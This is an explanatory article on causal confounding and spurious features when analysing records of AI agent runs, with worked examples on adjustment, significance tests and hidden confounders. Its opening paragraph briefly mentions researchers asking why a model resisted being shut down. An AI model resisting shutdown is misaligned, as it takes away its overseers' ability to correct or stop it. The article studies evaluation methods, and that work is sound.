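# Spurious features and causal confounding in evaluating AI agent behaviour

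## Causal graphs and the record of an agent's run

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps. It reads instructions, acts through tools or commands, sees the result and acts again. Developers and safety researchers evaluate agents by running them on sets of tasks and studying the records. Many of their questions are causal, such as which habits lead to success or why a model resisted being shut down. However, the records contain only associations between things that tended to occur together. Confounding occurs when two things are associated because a common cause produces both. A spurious feature is associated with an outcome but doesn't cause it.

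*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, found that on three benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results, such as writing unit tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. The paper describes this as a causal effect, saying that verification increases the likelihood of success. That may be true, but a more able model may both check its work more often and solve more tasks, and an easy task may leave an agent more room to check. Either would produce a gap in success rates even if checking had no effect. Statisticians have a compact vocabulary for separating these possibilities, and it applies to agents with little change.

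### What one run contains

A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one agent's attempt at a task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of spurious correlations in the memories of AI agents, includes a short example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent is told to put a cooled tomato on the countertop. It looks around and sees a fridge, two countertops and a sink. It goes to countertop 3, finds a tomato and an apple, takes the tomato, walks to the fridge, uses it to cool the tomato, and puts the tomato on countertop 1. The simulator returns a line of text after each action. The line after the sixth action is "task complete", and the record ends by marking the outcome as a success.

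Records of language-model agents usually hold more. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes a trajectory as τ = (g, s₀, …, s_T₋₁, a), where g is the goal, a is the final reply to the user, and each step s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t) consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) counts everything given to the agent before it acts as input, including the system prompt, the available tools and the configuration of the scaffold (the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls). Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, supports a standard trajectory format that also stores token counts and costs.

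An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has seen so far. For most current agents, the policy is the language model. The record shows what the policy did in one sequence of situations, but it does not contain the policy or show what the policy would have done if the fridge had been broken.

To look for patterns, an analyst describes each run using variables such as the type of task, the number of steps, whether the agent went to the fridge first, and whether it succeeded. The tomato run gives one value for each variable. An association between two variables exists only across many runs, so it depends on which runs the analyst has collected.

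### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows what causes what. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. "Directly" is relative to the graph's level of detail, since a more detailed graph could always add steps in between. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly, so the arrows never form a loop. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) also requires that any common cause of two variables in the graph be included, whether or not anyone measured it.

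*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) represents an agent's run as a causal graph. The state of the world at each step depends on the previous state and the agent's last action. The observation depends on the state of the world, the agent's internal memory depends on its previous memory and the new observation, and the next action depends on the memory. For a language-model agent, the text accumulated so far makes up much of this memory. The order of the steps fixes the direction of many arrows, because step 5 cannot cause step 2. But it does not show whether an early step caused a later one or whether something earlier still, such as the task instruction, caused both.

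Three arrangements of three variables are enough to build every larger graph. They differ in how conditioning on the middle variable affects the association between the two end variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, describe conditioning as filtering, where the analyst groups cases by the value of the middle variable and compares only cases within the same group.

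| Arrangement | Form | Ends associated before conditioning on the middle? | And after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → M → Y | Yes | No |
| Common cause (fork) | X ← C → Y | Yes | No |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | No | Yes |

These entries assume that the three variables have no other connection. They also ignore rare cases in which effects cancel exactly.

The tomato run contains a causal chain in which cooling the tomato lowers its temperature and the lower temperature makes the task succeed. Over many such runs, cooling is correlated with success. Among runs in which the tomato ended up cold, however, whether the agent performed the cooling action gives no further information about success, because the action affects success only through temperature. An analyst who controlled for temperature would therefore wrongly conclude that cooling the tomato is useless.

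The textbook example of a common cause is hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and violent crime. The two rise and fall together over the year, but the association disappears among days of equal temperature. Task difficulty may similarly cause agents' runs to be both longer and more likely to fail. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which collects 1,000 runs from four existing benchmarks, harder tasks took more steps, and failed runs were longer than successful ones on every benchmark but one. If difficulty causes both length and failure, cutting runs short will not make them succeed. The paper also offers a different explanation, that agents in open-ended environments keep exploring when they are failing, in which case failing lengthens the run. The exception was BFCL, a benchmark whose rules end an interaction as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a struggling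 agent has little chance to continue.

Chains and common causes produce the same statistical pattern, as the table shows, so an analyst cannot tell them apart using data on the three variables alone. The distinction matters because conditioning on a common cause removes an error, while conditioning on the middle of a chain removes the effect under study. To tell them apart, the analyst needs outside knowledge, for instance that the task was fixed before the agent took its first step.

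Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two causes, can by contrast create an association between causes that are unrelated. Pearl and colleagues illustrate this with two independent fair coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. Among the tosses on which the bell rang, three results are equally likely (heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads), so the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3. That probability rises to 1 if the second coin shows tails and falls to 1/2 if it shows heads.

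Filtering on a consequence of the collider can also create an association between its causes. Suppose we learn about the bell only from an unreliable witness, who reports every ring but also reports one in half of the tosses where the bell stayed silent. Among the tosses with a reported ring, the first coin shows heads with probability 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57, but this falls to 0.5 once we know the second coin shows heads. The association is weaker than when we filter on the bell itself. A rule that decides which runs to keep or retrieve can also be a collider, and a later section covers these selection effects.

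In a larger graph, two variables may be connected by a path, which is any sequence of connected arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open unless it contains a collider, which blocks it. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path at that point. Conditioning on a collider, or on something the collider causes, removes the block there. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked, and normally associated if at least one is open.

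In the verification finding, two paths may connect checking to success. One runs directly from checking to success, and the other runs backwards from checking to the model's ability, then forwards to success. If both are open, the gap between 13% and 87% combines the effect of checking with the influence of ability, in unknown proportions.

### Observing and intervening

Conditioning leaves the world as it was and narrows attention to some of the cases. An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation keeps the two apart:

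- P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of Y = y among cases where X happened to take the value x.
- P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y = y if someone set X to x in every case.

In the graph, do(X = x) deletes every arrow pointing into X and leaves the others in place. *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the same textbook by Pearl and colleagues, uses ice cream sales as an example. Closing every shop in the city would cut the arrow from temperature to sales. Sales would then no longer indicate the weather, and the crime rate would not change. So P(crime | low sales) is lower than average, because low sales are a sign of cold days, while P(crime | do(low sales)) is the ordinary crime rate.

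For the agents that check their work, the corresponding experiment would choose runs at random and add a verification step to those runs only. The model's ability could then not affect which runs included a check, so any remaining difference in success would be an effect of checking. Records made without such an experiment give P(success | check) directly, but calculating P(success | do(check)) from them requires a causal graph and, where confounders exist, an adjustment for them, which the next section explains.

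The notation assumes that the intervention changes X and affects other variables only through X. This assumption can fail with a language model. An added instruction to write unit tests could also make the model more cautious in the rest of the task, and the experiment would then measure the combined effect of both changes.

*DetourBench* (2026) ran a tightly controlled experiment on one sentence in its instructions, which named a helpful view that the agent could open. It deleted the sentence in half of 960 runs, across four models and 40 problems, but kept the view available with the same link. Use of the view fell by 63 percentage points and success by 41, so the sentence was a cause of success. The same kind of experiment on a spurious feature should find a change in success near zero.

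### What makes a feature spurious

A feature X is spurious with respect to an outcome Y if the two are associated but changing X would not change Y. In symbols, P(Y | X = x) varies with x while P(Y | do(X = x)) does not. Such an association can come from a common cause, selection on a collider, or coincidence in a small sample, although a coincidence should fade as runs accumulate.

Machine-learning papers often use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm. Those judgments can differ from the causal one. For example, the range of the tide predicts how bright the night will be, and will continue to for a very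 long time, because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is still spurious in the statistical sense, which is the sense used here, because reducing the tide by damming the bay would not make the night darker.

Many features have an association with success that is partly causal and partly spurious. Checking one's work probably helps to some degree, but a confounder may make it look more helpful than it is. Its association with success would then be confounded but not wholly spurious, and it would be useful to estimate how much of the difference in success rates would remain if an experimenter controlled whether the agent checked its work.

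### Where a spurious feature can mislead

An agent may itself act on a spurious feature. Déletang and colleagues built a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar and a floor of grass or sand. They trained agent A only in mazes where the floor type indicated which side the pill was on, and agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents reached the pill about 99% of the time in the kinds of maze agent A had trained in. When the researchers moved the pill at random and left the floor unchanged, agent B still found it with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536 with the pill on the left and 0.473 with it on the right, roughly chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A's turn followed the floor almost every time. The floor is a spurious sign of the reward because it does not affect where the pill is, but it does cause agent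 A's behaviour. Since "spurious" always applies to a particular pair of variables, evaluators have to specify which pair they mean.

The collection of runs may contain a spurious association even if no agent relies on it. In ALFWorld records, *The Trap of Trajectory* reports a correlation of 0.62 between going to the fridge first and succeeding. The correlation is 0.03 among tasks of the same type, so task type accounts for nearly all of the overall correlation. The tomato run could not reveal this, because the association comes from the mix of tasks. In that run, the agent went to a countertop before the fridge and still succeeded. An analyst who treated the 0.62 correlation as causal might advise every agent to start at the fridge, even when the task is to heat a potato.

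The error can also come from whoever scores the runs. Mohammadi tested language models as judges of another model's runs on a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. Its verdicts depended instead on the kind of support case, with flag rates on correct runs ranging from 0% to 76%. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs.

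A high score cannot distinguish these situations, because it is an average of outcome labels and that average can be high in all of them. An agent that follows the floor does well as long as the test mazes keep the match. A habit can seem to cause success when it is only more common on easy tasks, and a judge can give good marks for something unrelated to the work. Even an accurate pass mark doesn't show how the agent got there. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 passing runs of coding agents and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to produce a correct patch.

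The evaluator tests each possible source of the error differently. To test the agent, the evaluator changes the cue and runs the agent again. To test the collection, the evaluator compares runs that share the suspected common cause. To test the judge, the evaluator keeps the run the same except for one known fault and checks whether the verdict changes.

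## Observed confounders and conditional-independence tests

A confounder is observed if the record contains it. Task type is almost always observed, because the evaluator chose the tasks. An evaluator can remove the influence of an observed confounder by conditioning on it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 200 runs of a household agent, 100 on tasks that involve cooling something and 100 on other tasks. The agent goes to the fridge first in 80 of the cooling runs and 10 of the others. It completes 90% of the cooling tasks and 40% of the other tasks, whether or not it goes to the fridge first.

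| | Fridge first | Elsewhere first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 |
| Other tasks | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 0 |
| All runs | 76 of 90 (84%) | 54 of 110 (49%) | 35 points |

The 35-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Cooling tasks are easier for this agent, and they make up 89% of the fridge-first runs but only 18% of the rest.

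The adjustment formula turns the within-group comparison into an estimate of what an intervention would do:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_c P(Y = y | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c)

The adjusted success rate averages the rates within each task type, weighted by how common each type is among all runs. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, whether or not the agent starts at the fridge. The ordinary rate P(success | fridge first) averages the same two numbers but weights them by how common each type is among fridge-first runs, which gives 84%. The adjusted rate still depends on the mix of tasks in the collection. If 80% of the tasks involved cooling, the adjusted rate would be 80% instead of 65%, both for runs that start at the fridge and for those that don't.

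The formula works only if C blocks every path that starts with an arrow pointing into X, and if X causes nothing in C. It also needs runs of both kinds in every group. If the agent had started at the fridge in all 100 cooling runs, the evaluator would have no other cooling runs to compare them with. Even when both kinds are present, having few runs of one kind makes its success rate imprecise. Only 10 of the runs on other tasks began at the fridge, so one more success would have raised their success rate from 40% to 50%.

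Sorting runs into groups can also reverse a gap. Suppose that starting at the fridge wastes time and so lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, both in cooling tasks and in other tasks. Fridge-first runs succeed in 68 of 80 cooling tasks (85%), compared with 19 of 20 (95%) for the remaining runs. In other tasks, fridge-first runs succeed in 3 of 10 (30%), compared with 36 of 90 (40%). Yet in the pooled records, fridge-first runs succeed 79% of the time and the remaining runs 50%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

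It happens in real records too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But across different agents on the same bug, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

Within each agent, task difficulty may again be the common cause, since it can affect both success and strategy (*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, 2026). Comparing agents on the same bug removes difficulty as a confounder but introduces the agent's ability, since a stronger agent may both work longer and succeed more often. So neither comparison measures the effect of taking more steps. These records don't let us hold both the agent and the task fixed, because each agent attempted each bug only once.

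### Holding both the task and the model fixed

Repeated attempts make this possible. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used them to check programs that predict, partway through a run, whether it will fail. The usual score for such a predictor is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

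The paper's opening example has two tasks with ten attempts each. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate, and nothing from the runs themselves, scores 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same rating.

On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall but 0.5 among attempts at the same task by the same model. Predictors that read the first five turns of the run scored 0.69 overall but only 0.54 within the same task and model. Most of their apparent ability to identify failing runs therefore came from identifying hard tasks. This may help a developer decide where to use computing power, but it helps little in deciding which run to stop.

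*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to argue for a cause of failure. It reports that, among 515 pairs of a model and a task where some runs succeeded and others failed, runs were more likely to succeed when the agent kept to the tools that successful runs of that task typically use. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain a difference within a pair. However, an accident early in a run, such as misreading a file, could both lead the agent to use other tools and make it fail. The paper's causal conclusion assumes there are no such common causes.

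### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer, as in the example of the tomato's temperature. Suppose that running unit tests raises the share of bug-free patches from 50% to 70%, and that 90% of bug-free patches pass the final evaluation, compared with 20% of buggy ones. Running tests then raises the success rate from 55% to 69%. If an analyst compares tested and untested patches separately within the bug-free and buggy groups, the difference disappears and testing looks useless.

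The fridge table shows the same pattern, so the evaluator has to rely on the order of events. Variables settled before the action in question, such as the task, the model, the available tools and the step limit, are good candidates for adjustment. Anything measured later needs more care. For example, the number of steps depends on what the agent does, but the causal graph for the tomato task in *The Trap of Trajectory* lists it as a background variable, alongside the kitchen layout. Elsewhere, the same appendix treats a low step count as a collider.

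### Testing for conditional independence

In real records, the gap within a group is almost never exactly zero, even when the feature has no effect, so the evaluator needs to know whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A conditional-independence test calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if X and Y were independent given C. By convention, analysts call a result significant and reject conditional independence when the p-value is below 0.05.

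*The Trap of Trajectory* uses such tests to find spurious features in agents' records. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the association between the feature and the outcome across all runs.
2. Measure it again, conditional on the suspected confounder.
3. Test both associations for significance.
4. Correct for the number of pairs tested.

A pair passes as spurious if its overall association is significant and its conditional association is not.

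#### Partial correlation

For numerical variables, the paper measures the conditional association by partial correlation:

ρ_XY·C = (ρ_XY − ρ_XC × ρ_YC) / (√(1 − ρ_XC²) × √(1 − ρ_YC²))

Here ρ_XY is the ordinary correlation between X and Y, and ρ_XC and ρ_YC are defined the same way. The product ρ_XC × ρ_YC is the correlation between X and Y that C would produce on its own, so the numerator is the part that C doesn't explain. In the fridge table, starting at the fridge correlates at 0.369 with success and 0.704 with task type, and success correlates at 0.524 with task type. Since 0.704 × 0.524 = 0.369, the numerator is zero.

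Now suppose the feature and the outcome have a correlation of 0.62, and their correlations with the confounder are 0.80 and 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.62 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.02, and dividing it by 0.60 × 0.66 gives about 0.05. A confounder can only explain away a correlation of 0.62 if it is strongly related to both variables, because the product of its two correlations can't reach 0.62 unless each is at least that large.

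Fisher's z-transformation is used to test whether a partial correlation r is significant. The analyst computes z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and multiplies its absolute value by √(n − k − 3), where n is the number of runs and k is the number of variables in the conditioning set C. A result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,200 runs, a partial correlation of 0.05 gives about 1.7 and a p-value of 0.08. *The Trap of Trajectory* labels results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 "partially spurious" and keeps them for further inspection.

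#### Conditional mutual information

Partial correlation captures only straight-line relationships, and it averages over the groups. If starting at the fridge helped in cooling tasks and hurt equally in heating tasks, the average could be zero even though the habit mattered in both. For categories such as task type, the paper instead uses conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | C) = Σ p(x, y, c) × log [ p(x, y | c) / (p(x | c) × p(y | c)) ]

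The fraction compares how often two values occur together in a group with how often they would if they were independent. In the fridge table, 72% of cooling runs both start at the fridge and succeed, which equals 0.80 × 0.90, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same holds for every other combination, so the total is zero, as it always is under conditional independence.

An estimate of conditional mutual information from a limited number of runs will usually be slightly above zero by chance. A permutation test shows how large an estimate to expect from chance alone. The analyst shuffles the "fridge first" labels among the cooling runs, separately shuffles them among the other runs, and recalculates the estimate. Each shuffle keeps the number of fridge-first runs and the number of successes in each group but breaks any link between fridge-first and success. The p-value is the share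 of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. *The Trap of Trajectory* uses 1,000 shuffles. The shuffling has to stay within groups because mixing labels across task types would also destroy the association that task type creates, and the confounder would then make the result look significant.

For groups of fewer than five runs, the paper applies a standard correction that adds one imaginary run to each combination of values. For example, if a group has four runs, and both fridge-first runs succeeded while both others failed, the correction changes the counts from 2, 0, 0, 2 to 3, 1, 1, 3 and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. This steadies the estimate but also pulls small groups towards independence.

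#### Testing many pairs

An evaluator who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs at the 5% level should expect about 50 significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to a chosen level q. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, and counts the first k results as significant.

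*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether agents were less accurate on questions where their actions varied more between repeated runs, controlling for difficulty. The p-values for its four models were <0.001, 0.025, 0.028 and 0.877. With q = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so three of the four associations remain significant. Holm's method, which is stricter because it controls the chance of even one false discovery, would keep only the first.

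Both corrections use a stricter threshold to guard against claiming an association that isn't there. When an analyst wants to show that an association has vanished, the stricter threshold makes that easier to claim, because a conditional association that fails to meet it counts as absent.

### What a non-significant result can show

In *The Trap of Trajectory*, three correlations from simulated environments, including the fridge-first correlation, fall sharply after conditioning. The last column of the table below gives the smallest partial correlation that would be significant if each run counted as one independent observation.

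| Environment | Feature | Confounder | Correlation with success | After conditioning | Runs | Smallest significant value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Fridge first | Task type | 0.62 | 0.03 | 1,200 | 0.06 |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | Thermometer first | Task type | 0.54 | 0.08 | 191 | 0.14 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product rated above 4.3 stars | Brand | 0.51 | 0.09 | 81 | 0.22 |

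In all three cases the confounder accounts for most of the original correlation, but it is less clear whether it accounts for all of it. For the 1,200 household runs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation is about −0.03 to 0.09, so any remaining association is small. For the 81 shopping runs, the interval is about −0.13 to 0.30, which is compatible with no association between rating and success, but also with a fairly strong one.

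Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an association that exists. With 81 runs, the test would detect a true partial correlation of 0.15 only about a quarter of the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.31 for the test to have the conventional 80% power.

So a rule that treats "not significant" as "spurious" is easiest to satisfy when there is little data. The shopping environment had the fewest runs and produced the most confirmed spurious pairs, 10,545 out of 21,972. The paper attributes this to the large number of product attributes and shopping instructions, which is plausible, but low statistical power would also raise the count. However, the paper also requires each pair to pass a separate test on edited runs.

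Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues handle the problem better. Before interpreting the absence of a signal in one set of coding runs, they calculated that they could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more with their data. A non-significant result there makes a strong early warning signal unlikely but does not rule out a weak one. An evaluator who wants to call a feature spurious could likewise decide in advance how large an effect would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes it.

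### Building a graph from many tests

The tests so far each concern one pair of variables and a confounder that someone already suspected. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses many such tests to work out a causal graph. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, describe how it finds which variables are directly connected:

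1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent.
3. For each pair still connected, test for independence given one neighbour of either variable, then given two neighbours, and so on. Delete the line as soon as a test finds independence.
4. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left for a larger test.

A second stage turns some of the lines into arrows. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) explains that this stage uses the sets of variables that led to lines being removed, because two variables were independent given the set. Suppose X and Y both connect to Z but not to each other. If the set that made X and Y independent does not include Z, then Z must be a collider, and the arrows point from X and Y into Z.

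Every pair of variables in the fridge table is associated at first, so the algorithm keeps all three lines. It then finds that starting at the fridge and succeeding are independent given task type, and deletes the line between them. Since the two are independent only after conditioning on task type, task type isn't a collider, but it could be a common cause or the middle of a chain. The algorithm therefore leaves the two remaining lines undirected. The evaluator can direct both away from task type, because the task came first.

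*The Trap of Trajectory* supplies much of this outside knowledge before any testing. ALFWorld's rules state that cooling an object changes its temperature, for example, so the researchers add an arrow from cooling to temperature. They also forbid arrows that point backwards in time. These constraints should prevent many mistakes, but they make the finished graph depend partly on the researchers' reading of each environment, so an error in that reading would carry over into the list of spurious features.

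#### Faithfulness

The algorithm treats every independence in the data as evidence of a missing connection. This is correct only if the data are faithful to the graph, meaning that two variables are independent given some set exactly when that set blocks every path between them. The assumption fails when effects cancel out.

Suppose an agent rereads its instructions mostly when a task is hard. On 100 easy tasks, it succeeds in 18 of the 20 runs where it rereads them and 60 of the 80 where it doesn't. On 100 hard tasks, it succeeds in 52 of the 80 runs where it rereads them and 10 of the 20 where it doesn't. Rereading raises the success rate by 15 points on both kinds of task. But the pooled success rate is 70% with or without rereading, so the PC algorithm deletes the edge between rereading and success in its first round and never tests the pair within each level of difficulty. Anyone who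 checks for confounding only when the overall association is significant would miss the effect for the same reason.

Exact cancellation is rare. Kalisch and Bühlmann note that, in a precise mathematical sense, almost all distributions that a graph can generate are faithful to it. But with limited data, an approximate cancellation causes the same error. Their proof that the algorithm finds the right connections as the data grow also assumes that every non-zero partial correlation stays far enough from zero to detect. With 81 runs, the algorithm will delete any connection whose estimated partial correlation is within about 0.22 of zero in even one test.

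### Confounders on a continuous scale

Task type has only a handful of values, so an evaluator can examine each one separately. But task difficulty may vary continuously, in which case there might be no two runs with exactly the same difficulty.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on what these tests can detect. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence does not hold, however large the sample. An analyst could do equally well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

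*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why. C is a random number, and A and B are each made by adding separate random noise to C's thirtieth decimal digit. A and B are strongly associated, and C explains the association completely. But an analyst who doesn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal place will think C is irrelevant and conclude that A and B are linked in some other way. For any genuine conditional association, there is a hidden arrangement of this kind that the test can't distinguish from it.

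The theorem does not apply when the confounder takes only a few values. Shah and Peters point out that the analyst can then run an ordinary independence test for each value and combine the results. The theorem is therefore not an objection to adjusting for task type, model or scaffold, but it does apply to adjusting for a continuous difficulty score or a numerical representation of the instruction text.

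In those cases the analyst has to assume something about the data, often smoothness, which here means that runs on tasks of similar difficulty behave similarly. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study tests that sort observations into bins by the value of the confounder and shuffle within each bin. Narrow bins hold the confounder nearly constant but leave few observations to compare. They show that, under smoothness assumptions, even tests with two observations per bin can lose only a limited amount of power.

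Adjusting for task difficulty with wide bins leaves some confounding. For example, a "medium difficulty" bin might contain 200 runs, half on easier tasks and half on harder ones. The agent checks its work in 60% of the easier runs and 40% of the harder ones, and it succeeds in 80% of the easier runs and 60% of the harder ones, whether it checks or not. Within the bin, runs with a check succeed 72% of the time and runs without one 68%, so checking still appears to help by 4 percentage points after the adjustment.

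He and colleagues doubt that contrived cases like the thirtieth decimal place explain why these tests so often fail in practice. They attribute most false alarms in a widely used family of tests to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the confounder. These errors leave behind an association between the variables.

### Noisy measurements of a confounder

An evaluator may also control for the right confounder but measure it poorly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a much noisier measure, left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repeats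 of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a significant but spurious association 92% of the time.

Larger samples make this worse because they make it easier to detect any association that remains after adjusting for a poorly measured confounder. Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that the error rate was highest when the measurement was moderately reliable. A later paper, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, found that this pattern was an artifact, which removes a reason to think that partly improving a poor measurement could increase the error rate.

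Measures of task difficulty can be very noisy for AI agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs that none of their 19 agents fixed, even though each needed at most ten changes to a single file and human annotators expected each fix to take less than an hour. The correct patches for these bugs did not differ significantly in size from those for 25 bugs that every agent fixed. An evaluator who used patch size to control for difficulty would put both sets in the same group.

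Measuring difficulty by the agents' own success rate avoids that mismatch. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* calculates difficulty from the average correctness of all four models, so each model's results are part of the variable used to adjust them. Adjusting for it could remove some of a real association along with the confounding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues leave out the run they are predicting when they calculate a task's failure rate for their overall scores.

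Measurement error in a confounder can make a spurious feature appear to have an effect, and a small sample can make a real effect look spurious.

### Runs that are not independent

The significance thresholds above assume that runs are independent, but ten attempts at the same task by the same model usually provide less information than ten attempts at different tasks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard measure of this loss, the design effect 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group.

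Suppose 1,200 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 120 tasks, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.7. The design effect is 7.3, so the runs estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 164 independent runs would. If the feature under study is also the same in every attempt at a task, the smallest significant correlation rises from about 0.06 to 0.15. If the feature varies freely between attempts, this increase is much smaller.

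*The Trap of Trajectory* has a more extreme case, a dataset of 272 chat sessions that come from only ten long conversations. The correlation between mentioning music practice and improving at it fell from 0.48 to 0.06 after the researchers conditioned on how much the speakers discussed hobbies. The original 0.48 would be highly significant if all 272 sessions were independent, but if only the ten conversations were, it would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant. The effective sample size lies between ten and 272, depending on how similar the sessions within a conversation are.

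The usual remedy is to treat the group as the unit of analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates standard errors that grow as the scores within a group become more alike. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole model–task pairs instead of single runs. In their permutation tests, they shuffle outcomes only among attempts at the same task by the same model.

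Dependence between observations can also create an association without any confounder. In an example from Lee and Ogburn (2019), *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, one coin flip decides whether X rises or falls steadily from one observation to the next, and a separate flip decides the same for Y. X and Y are unrelated, but in any single series they move either together or in opposite directions, so they always look strongly related. Conditioning on other variables does not always remove such associations. *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects* (2026) states that, for people in a social network, adjusting for summary measures of the network generally fails to remove them.

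An agent that keeps its memory between runs can produce a series like this, in which its habits and success rate both drift over hundreds of runs. Lee and Ogburn note that the spurious association averages out across independent series, whereas an association due to confounding keeps the same direction. An evaluator could therefore start the agent several times with an empty memory and treat each series, however long, as a single observation.

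## Hidden confounders

A confounder is hidden if the record doesn't contain it. Suppose the log of the 200 household runs had no column for task type. The evaluator would see that 76 of the 90 fridge-first runs succeeded, compared with 54 of the 110 others. At least two explanations fit these counts exactly:

- Task type causes both the first move and success, and the first move does nothing. Making every run start at the fridge would leave the success rate at 65%.
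- All the tasks are alike, and starting at the fridge raises the chance of success from 49% to 84%. Making every run start there would raise the overall success rate from 65% to 84%.

Both explanations give the same probability to every combination of first move and outcome, so no test on these two columns can tell them apart. More runs would measure the 35-point gap more precisely but wouldn't show what causes it. Choosing the first move at random would settle the question, because no hidden cause could then influence it, but the evaluator may have only the log.

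### Likely hidden causes in agent records

A log usually identifies the task but rarely records how hard it was for the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 19 coding agents and compared 12 bugs that none of them fixed, though the fixes were short, with 25 similar bugs that all of them fixed. Only five of the 90 recorded features differed significantly between the two groups, close to the number that chance would produce. When they read the best agents' runs, they found that the agents had located the right file in all 12 cases. In ten, the agents had misjudged which part of the program to change or how far the change should go. The log did not measure how much of this judgment each bug required.

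*Last Step Matters* (2026) grouped web-research tasks by difficulty, measured by an agent's success rate over eight attempts. The agent switched to a different line of inquiry at least once in 95.0% of runs on hard tasks and 64.1% of runs on easy ones. Because switching was common in every group, the paper concludes that difficulty alone does not explain why early signs of uncertainty predict failure poorly. But eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. If an agent solves a task half the time on average, there is a 29% chance that it will succeed in two or fewer of the eight attempts, or in six or more.

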